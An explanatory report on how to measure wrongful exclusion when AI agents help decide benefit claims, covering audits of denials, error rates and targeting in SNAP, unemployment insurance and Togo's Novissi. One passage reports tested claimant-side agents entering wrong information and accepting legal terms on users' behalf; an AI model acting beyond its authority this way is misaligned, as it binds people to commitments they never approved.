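# Measuring who an AI agent wrongly excludes when it administers public services

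## How AI agents came to decide benefit claims, and what wrongful exclusion is

Wrongful exclusion occurs when a public programme fails to help someone who is entitled to help under its own rules. The problem long predates computers, since clerks lose papers, offices misread regulations, and people give up on forms they cannot follow. Governments now use artificial intelligence for parts of running these programmes, and some have begun to try AI agents. An AI agent here is a system built on a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce it) that carries out several steps of a case, such as asking questions, reading documents, querying databases, and proposing or issuing a decision. Such a system can repeat one mistake across thousands of claims, but it can also notice a missing document that a tired clerk would have overlooked. Agencies need measurements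 to find out which happens more often, and they have generally measured money paid in error more closely than help withheld in error.

Much of the public record comes from the United States, especially from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the food aid formerly called food stamps. Roughly 36 million Americans receive it, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

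### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a cleaner with two children has lost half her hours and wants food aid. Under the procedure that Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluation as Due Process*, she can apply online or at a local welfare office. But she may never submit a claim, because she wrongly thinks she earns too much or gives up on a long form on a small phone. In 2022 only a quarter of unemployed Americans applied for unemployment insurance, and most of the others believed they were ineligible. Some were surely right, but claim files can't show which ones because none of them applied.

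The agency then checks her identity by comparing her name and birth date with other records or her face with a photograph. A surname changed at marriage or transposed digits can stop a genuine applicant at this step.

Federal rules then require an interview, at which a worker verifies what the applicant has told the agency and reviews documents on her residence and income. Offices often hold interviews only during working hours, and Ho and colleagues note that people commonly cite the interview as the largest barrier to SNAP. *More Than 770,000 Children Are No Longer Receiving SNAP Benefits* (Santa Cruz, 2026) reports that the share of Massachusetts applicants who could not reach a worker on the state's assistance line rose from 61% to nearly 81%. A cleaner who calls during her lunch break and reaches nobody may miss the interview even though she qualifies for aid.

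A person or a program must now work out her monthly income, decide who belongs to the household, subtract the permitted deductions and compare the result with a limit. Projecting her earnings from one unusually good week over a month can push her over that limit. Small inconsistencies can also lead to wrongful exclusion. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* gives the example of a person who qualifies for a benefit but loses it after reporting slightly different incomes on two aid applications.

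The decision may be a refusal or an award that is too small, which also deprives her of something she is due. The notice should give the reason. If it says only "missing verification" without naming the payslip, she cannot easily fix the problem. Payment can then come late. Before the pandemic, American unemployment agencies made about 90% of first payments within three weeks. That share fell to nearly 50%, and around 10% of initial applicants early in the pandemic waited more than seventy days. For a household with no savings, a correct decision after seventy days is a partial failure. She must also prove her case again when the claim comes up for renewal, at intervals ranging from six months to two years or more. A family whose circumstances have not changed can lose its aid because a letter went to an old address.

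### What AI does in this work at the end of 2026

American states started by automating fraud detection. In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS that accused about 40,000 people of fraud. The state later reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and found no fraud in 93% of them. During the pandemic, states turned to chatbots to relieve their call centres, and nearly three-quarters had launched one by mid-2020. Most of these chatbots only select prewritten answers, but Indiana's composes its own. Ho and colleagues tested it with questions about unemployment pay. It did well on nuanced questions of eligibility but badly on timing and arithmetic. For example, it told a hypothetical claimant that her earnings met requirements when they did not. Wrongly telling people that they don't qualify would be harder to detect, because they may never apply, which leaves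 no claim to review.

Newer tools work on the claim itself. In Riverside County, California, about a dozen staff of the children and families commission use an agent from the company Nava and the nonprofit Amplifi to fill in application forms. The agent searches the organisation's databases, lists missing information at the start, marks each field it has filled and explains where the entry came from, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery*. The caseworker then corrects and approves the form. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. In Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes, six state agencies have committed to using AI tools for new eligibility checks and 21 more are considering them, according to Stanford Health Policy's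 *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully* (2026). The article summarises an analysis by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, who think language models are well suited to extracting facts from a scanned payslip or a clinician's notes, but much less suited to judging whether an illness "significantly impairs" someone's ability to work.

The civic technology nonprofit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic are piloting a tool with a narrower task, the SNAP Policy Navigator. According to GovTech's *Civic Tech Partnership to Help Govt. Caseworkers Use AI*, caseworkers can use it to ask Anthropic's model Claude about a particular case, and Claude draws on current federal, state and county policy through a standard connection to outside data. The first version does not decide claims, though the partners may later add tools that draft letters and help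 review eligibility documents. Its answers can still affect who is excluded. A good answer may alert a worker to an exemption she did not know about, but a wrong answer given to every worker who asks would spread the same mistake across the office.

AI use is growing fastest in tools that look for payment errors, because states will soon have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their error rates are high. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions of dollars on untested systems that scan applications before benefits go out. Michigan's MiCARA reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors, but according to Blake, officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. Nevada has paid about $1 million for software from the analytics company SAS that gives potential errors a risk score,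 so that workers can check the most likely ones first. The state says the software has not caused any wrongful denials, or any delays. West Virginia has bought the same product, and Florida's legislature has set aside $4 million for machine learning.

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia insist that caseworkers make the decisions. The law partly explains this. Federal regulations reserve SNAP certification for public employees hired on merit. Researchers working for the federal food-aid agency read the regulations as requiring such an employee to make the final decision on every case, though the text does not use those words. The Department of Labor's guidance on unemployment insurance is contradictory. In 2021 the department reserved determinations for staff hired on merit, but its 2012 handbook accepts automated ones where the facts "lead to only one conclusion".

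An AI system can do more than advise officials without deciding every claim itself. With Google's help, Wisconsin trained a model on past unemployment decisions and used it on claims that were on hold. The model could lift the hold, which granted the benefit, or leave the claim for a person to examine. Officials emphasised that it denied nobody. State auditors found weekly projected error rates of between 5.5% and 26.8% during its six months of use, and criticised the agency for relying on its initial tests. A model that can only approve claims cannot refuse an entitled person, but it can leave her waiting. Nevada's unemployment agency uses generative AI to assemble the facts of a claim and recommend an outcome. Its planned tool for appeals reportedly cuts the time for a determination from several hours to five minutes, with a human referee reviewing the recommendation. If those five minutes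 include the review, the referee may not notice that a fluent draft omits a crucial document. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe how AI helps the Social Security Administration flag potential errors in disability decisions, a use that could protect claimants.

Systems that decide eligibility themselves are common in Medicaid. By May 2024, 48 states could determine Medicaid eligibility in real time at application, and in 28 of them the process was mostly automated. Most of these systems are older engines that run coded rules against databases. The nearest American case using newer technology is Kansas, whose labour department rebuilt its systems in 29 months and now leaves "auto-adjudication" to machines while staff handle the cases that need judgement. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) presents this as part of a move to agentic AI, but gives no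 count of refusals and does not make clear whether a language model or a set of fixed rules decides the claims. The vendor Promise advertises a combination of the two for routine benefit cases, but its advertising is not evidence of accuracy.

There are few well-documented cases, in the United States or elsewhere, of a language model deciding benefit claims on its own. i24NEWS's *The end of bureaucratic delays?* (2026) describes an AI system at Israel's welfare ministry that is meant to reduce social workers' paperwork while they keep their role. Agencies may soon go further. More than half of US federal agencies plan pilots of AI agents, while fewer than a third have a framework for overseeing them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026). For now, most of what is known about automation and wrongful exclusion comes from older systems and from tests.

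Claimants have begun to use agents as well. In *How should AI agents help people manage benefits? (Part 2)*, Propel tested leading products on a SNAP application. The agents found the right site, uploaded documents and spotted discrepancies, but they also entered wrong information and accepted legal terms on the user's behalf. Either mistake could later count against the applicant. Making applications easier to submit may also change how agencies behave. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 possible cases of AI-driven surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. The quickest defence is to make applying harder, for example by charging a fee, but this often makes access less equal.

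### Exclusion errors and inclusion errors

An exclusion error occurs when a person entitled to a benefit under the rules does not receive it, or receives it late or only in part, because of how the programme is run. An inclusion error occurs when a person receives a benefit they are not entitled to. Suppose an agency takes 100,000 applications in a year, 70,000 of them from entitled people, and for simplicity each applicant receives the full benefit or nothing.

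| | Receives the benefit | Does not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| **Entitled** | 63,000 (correct) | 7,000 (exclusion errors) |
| **Not entitled** | 2,000 (inclusion errors) | 28,000 (correct) |

The agency knows the column totals, since it paid 65,000 people and turned away 35,000. It does not know which row each person belongs in, because if it could reliably tell who was entitled, it would have made no mistakes. The table also omits everyone who never applied.

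Many of the 35,000 will have lost their claims without anyone deciding whether they qualified. A procedural denial is a refusal or closure for a missed step, such as an absent document or interview, without a finding that the person is ineligible. If the person met the real conditions of the benefit, the denial is an exclusion error even if the agency followed its procedure exactly. Propel puts the number of people who lost Medicaid for procedural reasons when states resumed eligibility checks after the pandemic at 17 million. Some of them had found other insurance or knew that they no longer qualified, so the figure is not a count of wrongful exclusions. It is impossible to tell from the files alone which people these were and which never opened the letter about their eligibility check.

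Overpayments are much easier to trace than wrongful refusals. Paying an ineligible household creates a series of transactions and an open case. An auditor can pick that case from the ledger, compare the declared income with wage records and work out how much the agency is owed. A refusal closes the file. The payslip that would have proved the cleaner's entitlement was never in it, no money moved, and unless she appeals or applies again, nobody has a reason to look at the case again.

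Official statistics reflect this difference. SNAP's quality control deals almost exclusively with payment errors, which include underpayments to people already on the programme but not people wrongly turned away. A separate federal measure put improper denials at 34% in 2019 and 45% in 2023, but it cannot fill in the table because it combines refusals of entitled people with refusals that were right in substance but wrong in procedure. PBS News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026) reports that SNAP enrolment fell by more than 13% in twelve months as stricter rules took hold, and Santa Cruz found that the number of children receiving aid in Arizona had dropped by 55% since July 2025. Falls of that size are good reason to suspect exclusion errors, but they do not show how many of the people who left were still entitled.

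Tightening checks usually trades one error for the other, because an agency has to infer entitlement from payslips, database matches and answers on a form, and on these an honest person with irregular work can look much like someone hiding income. If the invented agency demanded a second payslip, it might stop 800 of the 2,000 inclusion errors but lose another 1,500 entitled people who could not get the document in time. Mello and Nagireddy expect predictive tools to force the same choice on Medicaid agencies, between the risk of wrongly removing people and the risk of federal enforcement for keeping ineligible ones. Better data can reduce both errors. For example, an accurate wage record taken straight from the employer exposes hidden earnings and spares the cleaner her search for a payslip. Simpler rules can also reduce both, because there are fewer facts to prove and so fewer to get wrong.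 A test based on the county unemployment rate needs a single public figure, whereas a test of "medical frailty" needs a judgement about every claimant. But simplifying the rules also changes who qualifies, which may account for part of any fall in errors.

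## Choosing which error rate to report

The invented agency made 9,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, so its accuracy is 91%. Claimants learn little from that figure. If the agency mistakenly refused 2,000 entitled people and paid 7,000 others, instead of the reverse, its accuracy would still be 91%, but 5,000 more entitled people would receive their benefit. Accuracy is even less useful when few applicants qualify. If only 3 in 1,000 did, a program that refused everyone would be 99.7% accurate.

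Two better measures both start from the 7,000 entitled people whom the agency refused, but divide by different totals:

Wrongful-denial share = entitled people denied ÷ all people denied = 7,000 ÷ 35,000 = 20%

Exclusion rate = entitled people left without the benefit ÷ all people entitled = 7,000 ÷ 70,000 = 10%

A lawyer deciding whether to take on refused claimants needs the 20% figure, the share of refusals that are wrong. An entitled person wondering about her own chances of being wrongly refused needs the 10% figure. The wrongful-denial share also depends on how many ineligible people apply, so it can change while the entitled person's risk stays the same. If a radio campaign brought in another 35,000 ineligible applicants and the agency correctly refused them all, the wrongful-denial share would fall from 20% to 10%, but the same 7,000 entitled people would still be refused. If an online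 calculator instead kept 20,000 ineligible people from applying, the share would rise to 47%, again with no change for entitled people.

The exclusion rate is therefore the better headline figure, although it takes more work. An agency can estimate the wrongful-denial share by reinvestigating a random sample of refusals. For the exclusion rate, it also needs a rough estimate of how many of the people it pays are entitled. If the agency wrongly assumed that all 65,000 of its payments were correct, it would calculate 7,000 ÷ 72,000, or 9.7%. Either way, the result covers only people who applied.

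Poverty researchers usually call the exclusion rate "exclusion error". They pair it, as *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025) does, with "inclusion error", the share of recipients who are not poor. The agency's exclusion error is 10% of entitled people, while its inclusion error is 3.1% of the people it pays, so the two rates have different denominators. The 3.1% of payments that are wrong should instead be compared with the wrongful-denial share, which is the 20% of refusals that are wrong.

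Developers of predictive systems often quote the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen person with a condition higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe a Latin American child-welfare model with an AUC of 0.94. At the threshold that triggered alerts, the model had failed to flag roughly one in four of the children whom the state separated from their families. The auditors say that the AUC was inflated because such separations are rare (about 3 per 1,000 children). That is doubtful, since the AUC compares one child from each group, regardless of how large the groups are. But they are right that the AUC summarises performance across every possible threshold, while caseworkers receive alerts based on only one.

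### Small losses at every step

Suppose an agent takes each claim through five steps and each step passes 98% of entitled people. If the failures are independent, the fraction who pass all five is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 0.904. The process therefore wrongly excludes 9.6% of entitled people, about 6,700 of the 70,000.

Failures are rarely independent. A woman with two surnames may fail the identity match, the wage-record match and the document check for the same reason. If the same 1,400 people fail all five steps, the total loss is 2%, but if each step fails a different 1,400, it is 10%, or the 7,000 people in the running example. Testing each step separately would give the same results in both cases. To find the true loss, an agency can follow the same people through the whole process, or test each step only on those who passed the steps before it. With the second method, multiplying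 the pass rates gives the exact share of people who pass every step, however much the failures overlap.

The 2% case is better in total but harder to repair. Fixing the identity check would help nobody, because the next step would stop the same 1,400 people. Trying again may not help them either. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the model Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly answered "ineligible" in all three runs of a case about a 59-year-old veteran who qualified through an exemption. Three runs is a small sample, but a majority vote among them would have given the same wrong answer.

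Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, measured a real chain of this kind in Togo. The government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, and later extended it to the country's 100 poorest cantons (its smallest administrative areas). To receive money there, a person needed a voter card, access to a phone and a record of recent calls or texts. She also had to hear of the programme and register through a phone menu, and an algorithm then had to rank her among the poorest. The researchers estimated the share who met each condition:

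| Condition | Share who met it |
|---|---|
| Voter card | 83–98% |
| Phone and SIM card | 50–85% |
| Recent phone use | 72–97% |
| Tried to register | 35–46% |
| Succeeded in registering | 72% |
| Algorithm identified a poor person as poor | 47% |

Multiplying these figures as though they were independent implies that only about 4% to 13% of the poorest would have got through. This estimate is crude because most of the shares describe adults or subscribers in general, and the researchers warn against adding up overlapping sources of exclusion. Using a phone survey, they found that the algorithm identified 61% of the poor among people who had a voter card and had managed to register, compared with 47% in the whole survey. Using 61% instead makes the estimate about 1.3 times as high. Even so, not attempting to register excluded at least as large a share of people as the algorithm did, and a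 test of the algorithm alone would not have shown this.

### Attempts, people, households and months

Of the 245,454 subscribers who tried to register for rural Novissi, 176,517 succeeded, so 28% failed. But the average registration took four attempts, so about 75% of attempts failed, even before counting attempts by people who gave up. The per-person rate is the one to use for exclusion. The per-attempt rate measures the burden on applicants, and it can fall because people give up sooner, for example after one attempt instead of five.

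The error rate also depends on whether the agency counts individuals or households. In Togo's 2018–2019 survey, 35% of individuals had no phone of their own, but only 15% of households had no phone. Among rural women, 67% had no phone of their own. Novissi paid individuals, so a household rate would not have counted a woman as excluded if her husband owned the household's only phone. American food aid goes to households, so the household is the natural unit there, but the agency must still say how it counts a family whose award is too small because one child was left off the claim.

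The error rate also depends on how it accounts for time. If the 70,000 entitled people in the running example qualify for a full year, the agency owes them 840,000 monthly payments. If each of the 7,000 people wrongly refused gets the benefit after three months, they lose 21,000 payments, or 2.5% of the total. The rate per person is still 10%, while a count taken in December would show no one wrongly excluded.

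### How much each error costs

Counting months is a first step in measuring severity. Suppose instead that the benefit is $50 a week, and that 6,000 of the 7,000 people get it back after four weeks while the other 1,000 wait thirty weeks. They lose 54,000 weeks of benefit in total, worth $2.7 million. The average wait is under eight weeks, but the 1,000 bear more than half of the loss. Because the average doesn't show these long waits, an agency that publishes it should also publish how many people waited longer than, say, three months.

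Back pay can replace all the money someone lost without undoing what happened in the meantime. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *'I just wanted to give up'*, report on Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who was eligible for Medicaid but missed out on it in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system. The state reversed the decision after months of pushback. A table of final outcomes would list Noon as correctly covered. To find out whether people like her missed treatment, skipped meals or fell behind on rent, an agency would have to ask them after reinstating them.

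A lost dollar also does more damage to a poorer household. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2025) accounts for this by squaring each household's distance from the poverty line, so a family $40 short counts sixteen times as much as one $10 short. The choice of measure can change how good a reform looks. Yamin used household surveys from nine African countries to simulate two ways of dividing an aid budget, both based on the same income predictions. The usual method treats the predictions as exact and concentrates money on the households that look poorest, while Yamin's allows for error and spreads the money more widely. Yamin's method reached about 1.8 times as many poor people, but it needed only 6.7% less money to achieve the same average reduction in the poverty gap.

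### Exclusion by design

Those predictions came from proxy means tests, which estimate a household's consumption from traits an official can observe, such as housing quality, education and possessions. Governments use these tests where few people have payslips. A family with a solid roof and a motorcycle may score above the cutoff in a year when its harvest has failed. It then gets nothing, even if the official or AI agent follows the rules and calculates its score correctly.

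Yamin cites figures showing that, on average, basic proxy means tests in nine African countries missed about 72% of the poor, and about 37% of the households they selected were not poor. These averages imply that the tests selected only about 44 households for every 100 poor ones. Even a perfect ranking would have missed 56 of those 100 with only 44 places, so much of the exclusion came from selecting too few households.

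Aiken and colleagues removed this complication by making every method select the same number of people. Novissi had money for 29% of registrants in the eligible cantons, so the researchers calculated how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss, in both the rural programme and a hypothetical national one.

| Method of choosing recipients | Missed in rural programme | Missed in national programme |
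|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, Novissi's original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Poverty probability index (ten questions) | no data | 40% |
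| Proxy means test | used as the yardstick | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

The phone method was the best available in rural areas, but it still missed 53% of the people it was meant for. Nationally, a proxy means test would have done much better, but Togo had no registry on which to run one. The test's 37% error rate also understates the error to expect in practice, because the researchers built and evaluated the test on the same survey, and such tests become less accurate as they age. Both columns cover only phone owners. In the rural column, "poor" means poor according to a proxy means test, because the phone survey did not ask about consumption. That test explained about 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, so the 53% partly reflects differences between the phone method's estimates and the test's.

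A limited budget can exclude people in need however accurate the ranking is. In the national survey, 57% of the matched phone-owning households lived on less than $1.90 a day, so a flawless ranking with places for 29% would still have left out about half of them. Subtracting the exclusions that the budget makes unavoidable from the total leaves the ones caused by ranking errors. *AllotNet* (2026) tests a model that ranks households for humanitarian aid. In its survey data from Kismayo, Somalia, 641 households had poor food consumption, and the published error rates imply about 173 places. The ranking missed 478 of the 641 households, or 75%, but even a perfect ranking would have missed 468, so ranking errors caused only ten of the omissions. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) describes allocation under such scarcity as a rationing problem. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation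 Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of places is also a choice, and that adding some may do far more good than perfecting the ranking.

Eligibility rules also exclude people, and with them it is harder to distinguish intended exclusions from mistakes. Adults without dependents can generally receive American food aid for only three months in three years unless they work, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month. *Screening Out the Needy* (Cai, Kim and Leung, 2026) examines the return of this rule in five states after its suspension in the Great Recession. It compares childless recipients aged 45 to 49, who faced the rule, with those aged 50 to 55, who did not, in counties with and without it. The rule cut participation by 7%, with no sign of more work or higher earnings, and disproportionately removed people with lower incomes. Some of them had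 lawfully run out of time. Others may have worked enough hours or qualified for an exemption but failed to prove it, and those are exclusion errors. The 7% does not separate these groups, and neither does the paper's estimate that participants lost the equivalent of $2.19 for each dollar the government saved. Counting only the hassle for people who stayed on, the estimated loss was $1.27.

### Law or need

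Excluding the family whose harvest failed is clearly an error when measured against need, but not when measured against a law that makes the score decisive.

The case for judging an agent by the law is that its task is to apply a legislature's rules, and claimants can challenge a refusal only under those rules. Two auditors with the same file and regulations can usually agree on whether a refusal was right, but they may not agree on who is needy. When *AllotNet* gave the Kismayo ranking as many places as there were households in need, the ranking missed 18% of those with poor food consumption but 35% of those in need on a broader food-security scale. Even under a single definition of need, the measured error rate can be wrong. According to *A very poor means test?*, errors in reported consumption make proxy means tests look better than they are. Under a poverty line of $1.25 a day, the true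 targeting errors are 10% to 34% more frequent than measured, though the effect is small when the target is the poorest 30%. The need standard also carries a danger, because an agent that could bend the rules for families it considered desperate could also refuse entitled people it considered comfortable.

The argument for measuring exclusion against need instead of legal entitlement is that a government can lower the legal exclusion rate by narrowing the law. Suppose the legislature adds a condition that ends the entitlement of 10,000 of the 70,000 entitled people, including 3,000 whom the agency was already refusing. That leaves 4,000 exclusion errors among 60,000 entitled people. The exclusion rate falls from 10% to 6.7%, although 7,000 more people go without food aid.

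It seems best to judge the agent by the law, including its exemptions, and the programme by need, and to publish both results together. The two standards are sometimes the same. Novissi's rural mandate was to put the poorest people first, so the 53% error rate is a fair criticism of the phone method even if the algorithm ranked every subscriber exactly as intended. The same figures are a weaker criticism of the original rule for informal workers, which reached the poorest less often than random selection would have, but was meant to help people whom the lockdown had stopped from working.

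Developers may be tempted to measure errors against whatever the database already records, because that is more convenient. In the child-welfare system that Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe, the model was supposed to find children whose rights were at risk. It instead predicted entry into a programme that separates children from their families, a target chosen from five candidates because the model could predict it best. The equivalent for a benefits agency is to score an agent on its agreement with the thousands of past decisions on file, but an agent with a perfect score would repeat every wrongful refusal among them.

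## Auditing a random sample of denials

To score an AI agent against the truth instead of against old decisions, an agency has to find out whether each person in some sample of those it refused was eligible. Its ordinary records seldom help, because later evidence often exposes a mistaken payment but rarely a mistaken refusal. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decisions an agency wants to check determine the cases for which it learns the right answer.

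Suppose the invented agency thoroughly checks all 65,000 claims it paid last year, then tests a new agent on them. The test can show how many of those people the agent would wrongly refuse. But it leaves out the 7,000 entitled people whom the agency itself refused, so it cannot show whether the agent would refuse them too. Appeals supply the right answer only for those who appealed.

A denial audit selects denials at random and investigates each one afresh, so it can find wrongful denials that an audit of payments would miss. The US Department of Labor has audited random samples of unemployment insurance payments since 1987, according to Woodbury and Vroman's *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits*. Its national audit of denials began only in August 2001, according to the department's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*.

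### From the list to the verdict

The audit draws its sample from a list of every denial in the period, so anyone missing from the list cannot be selected. Under the Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, states date a denial by its notice or, if they sent none, by the day the denial entered their records. This keeps people on the list even if nobody told them of the decision. For refusals based on low past earnings, states wait about two weeks before drawing up the list, because wage records from another state or a federal employer may still arrive and change the decision. The list includes people refused for failing to report to the agency or over suspected identity theft, but not people denied under temporary programmes such as those of the pandemic. It also includes only formal, documented denials, so it omits anyone who gave up halfway through the form.

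The agency then divides the list by type of denial. The invented agency's 35,000 denials consist of 20,000 for missing evidence, 10,000 for income above the limit and 5,000 for suspected fraud. A random sample of 1,200 from the whole list would include only about 170 fraud cases, too few to support firm conclusions about them. Drawing 400 cases from each type avoids this problem. For missing evidence, the agency can pick a random number from 1 to 50, start at that place on the list and take every fiftieth case.

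American states sample denied unemployment claims every week. Claims are highly seasonal, so a sample drawn in only one month could miss mistakes made in another. Weekly sampling also helps an agency that uses an AI agent, because the supplier may change the model mid-year.

Reinvestigation is the expensive part of the audit. The auditor contacts the claimant, the employer and anyone else with relevant facts, and decides whether the claimant was entitled. The auditor should do this without seeing the agent's reasoning. If the agent logged "payslip missing", an auditor who has read the log may look for the payslip in the file, fail to find it and uphold the refusal. She is more likely to ask the employer what the claimant earned if she has not seen the log. State investigators in the American programme know both the outcome and the reason for it, because they review the agency's records and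 examine only the issue on which the claim failed.

The invented agency could also mix paid claims in with the refusals without telling auditors which is which. This would discourage auditors from assuming that the refusals were right. It would also let the agency estimate how many claims it wrongly paid, which it needs to calculate the exclusion rate.

### Weighting the results

Suppose the auditors find the following:

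| Reason for denial | Denials | Audited | Found wrong | Share wrong | Estimated wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 20,000 | 400 | 100 | 25% | 5,000 |
| Income above the limit | 10,000 | 400 | 40 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Suspected fraud | 5,000 | 400 | 80 | 20% | 1,000 |
| All | 35,000 | 1,200 | 220 | 20% (weighted) | 7,000 |

The simplest calculation, 220 ÷ 1,200, gives 18.3%, which is too low. Each audited denial for missing evidence stands for 50 people, but each audited fraud denial stands for only 12.5. The agency therefore has to multiply the share wrong in each type by the number of denials of that type, add up the results and divide by all denials:

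Weighted share = (20,000 × 25% + 10,000 × 10% + 5,000 × 20%) ÷ 35,000 = 20%

Another random sample would give a slightly different answer, so the agency should publish a 95% confidence interval. If it repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. For each type, let W be its fraction of all denials, p the share found wrong and n the number audited. Then:

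Margin = 1.96 × √(sum over types of W² × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin here is 2.6 percentage points, so the agency can report that between 17.4% and 22.6% of its denials, or roughly 6,100 to 7,900, were wrong. The auditors have identified only 220 of the people wrongly denied, so the agency can correct those cases immediately but does not know who the others are.

About 85% of the variance in the overall estimate comes from the denials for missing evidence, because there are so many of them. If the agency audited 761 of those, 263 of the income denials and 176 of the fraud denials, the overall margin would shrink to 2.2 points with the same 1,200 investigations. But the margin for fraud denials alone would grow from 3.9 points to 5.9, so an agency with a new fraud model might reasonably prefer equal samples.

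A small audit gives only a rough estimate of the share of denials that are wrong, even if the result is reported to several decimal places. If auditors find 10% of 150 denials wrong, the margin of error is 4.8 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5.2% to 14.8%. If they find 14% wrong among another 150 the following year, the increase could easily be due to chance. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

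### Denied Claims Accuracy

The American unemployment audit is called Denied Claims Accuracy. Each of 52 agencies (the states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico) investigates at least 150 denials a year of each of three types. Monetary denials concern past earnings or hours. Separation denials concern why the person lost the job, for example whether she quit or her employer dismissed her. Nonseparation denials concern continuing conditions, such as being available for work and looking for it. The Department of Labor gives these national results for July 2022 to June 2023:

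| Type of denial | Denials | Improper | Improper and still uncorrected | Audited without a claimant interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 1,430,307 | 11.26% ± 0.78 | 9.58% ± 0.71 | 56.74% |
| Separation | 1,406,929 | 11.05% ± 0.65 | 9.36% ± 0.58 | 49.35% |
| Nonseparation | 3,296,361 | 12.94% ± 0.69 | 10.79% ± 0.64 | 43.20% |

Weighted by the number of denials, about 12% were improper, or some 740,000 decisions. Fewer people were affected, because one person can receive several denials. The "still uncorrected" column excludes errors that the agency corrected or an appeal reversed before the auditors finished. Comparing the two columns shows that only about one improper denial in six had been corrected or reversed by then, though later appeals may have reversed more.

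These rates count improper denials, not all of which are exclusion errors. Suppose an agency refuses a man because it believes he quit, and the auditor finds that his employer laid him off. The denial was improper, but the auditor does not check whether he had earned enough to qualify or was looking for work. The audit's coding rules also count some denials as improper when the claimant was due no money, either because of another problem with the claim or because he never claimed a week of benefit. For this reason, the 12% overstates the share of refused people who should have received money. The investigation is kept narrow to limit the amount of data required, which is at most a third of that for an audit of a payment, where every condition is checked.

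*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a National Employment Law Project brief, uses the data to look for causes. In California, 97.45% of monetary denials contained an error, but only 25.58% were improper. States usually count earnings from the first four of the last five completed quarters, and if those earnings are too low, many states must also check more recent ones. California often handled this second check wrongly, but most of the people affected would have failed it anyway, which explains most of the difference between the two figures. An agency that published the 97% figure as its wrongful-denial share would overstate the problem almost fourfold.

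Nationally, states had reconsidered 7% of monetary denials without applying the alternative earnings period. This small group had an improper denial rate of 56% and accounted for more than a third of all improper monetary denials. O’Rourke suggests that these claims were harder cases with incomplete wage records, as happens when an employer misclassifies a worker as a contractor. That is plausible, though states may also reconsider a claim because somebody has noticed a mistake. Breaking down an AI agent's denials by the steps each claim went through could similarly show which step needs repair.

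The same breakdown for a single state can leave very few cases in a group. In Georgia, one group's improper-denial rate of 33.63% is based on two audited claims. Even state estimates for a whole denial type are imprecise. California's rate for nonseparation denials is 36.38%, with a margin of error of 9 points. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) includes an example report for an invented state, which shows a rate of 11.55% from 128 monetary denials, with a margin of 5.95 points. The formula for a simple random sample would give about 5.5. The official margin is wider because the weekly samples carry different weights.

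Denied Claims Accuracy has no dollar figure comparable to the overpayment rate, but a 1998 pilot study, which O'Rourke cites, estimated that wrongful denials might cost workers more than 3% of all regular state benefits paid. In 1986–87 the Department piloted three versions of the audit, including one that followed claimants from first application through each later decision. It adopted the simplest, which uses separate samples of payments and of each type of denial. Separate samples cannot show how failures at different steps overlap, as following the same people would have. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal* (2026) extends the programme to August 2028 with its method unchanged. A state with an AI agent can still add fields to the audit, such as whether a person or the software proposed the denial, and which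 version of the software.

### The food-aid error rate

SNAP's equivalent is the Case and Procedural Error Rate, the federal measure that combines wrong refusals with faulty procedure. It covers households that a state refused, cut off or suspended. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports a national rate of 43.81%, with state rates ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia.

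In fiscal 2023, 44.5% of the cases in which households lost or failed to get food aid contained an error, but the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* classifies the decision itself as inaccurate in only 17% of all such cases. A case also counts as an error if the notice was wrong or unclear, if the state acted too early or too late, or if it failed to follow the required procedure. Reviewers found 18% of notices inaccurate and 15% unclear. States took 13% of actions late and sent no notice in 7% of cases. The percentages do not add up to 44.5% because a case with several faults counts once. In roughly 27 of every 100 cases, the decision was accurate but something else was wrong.

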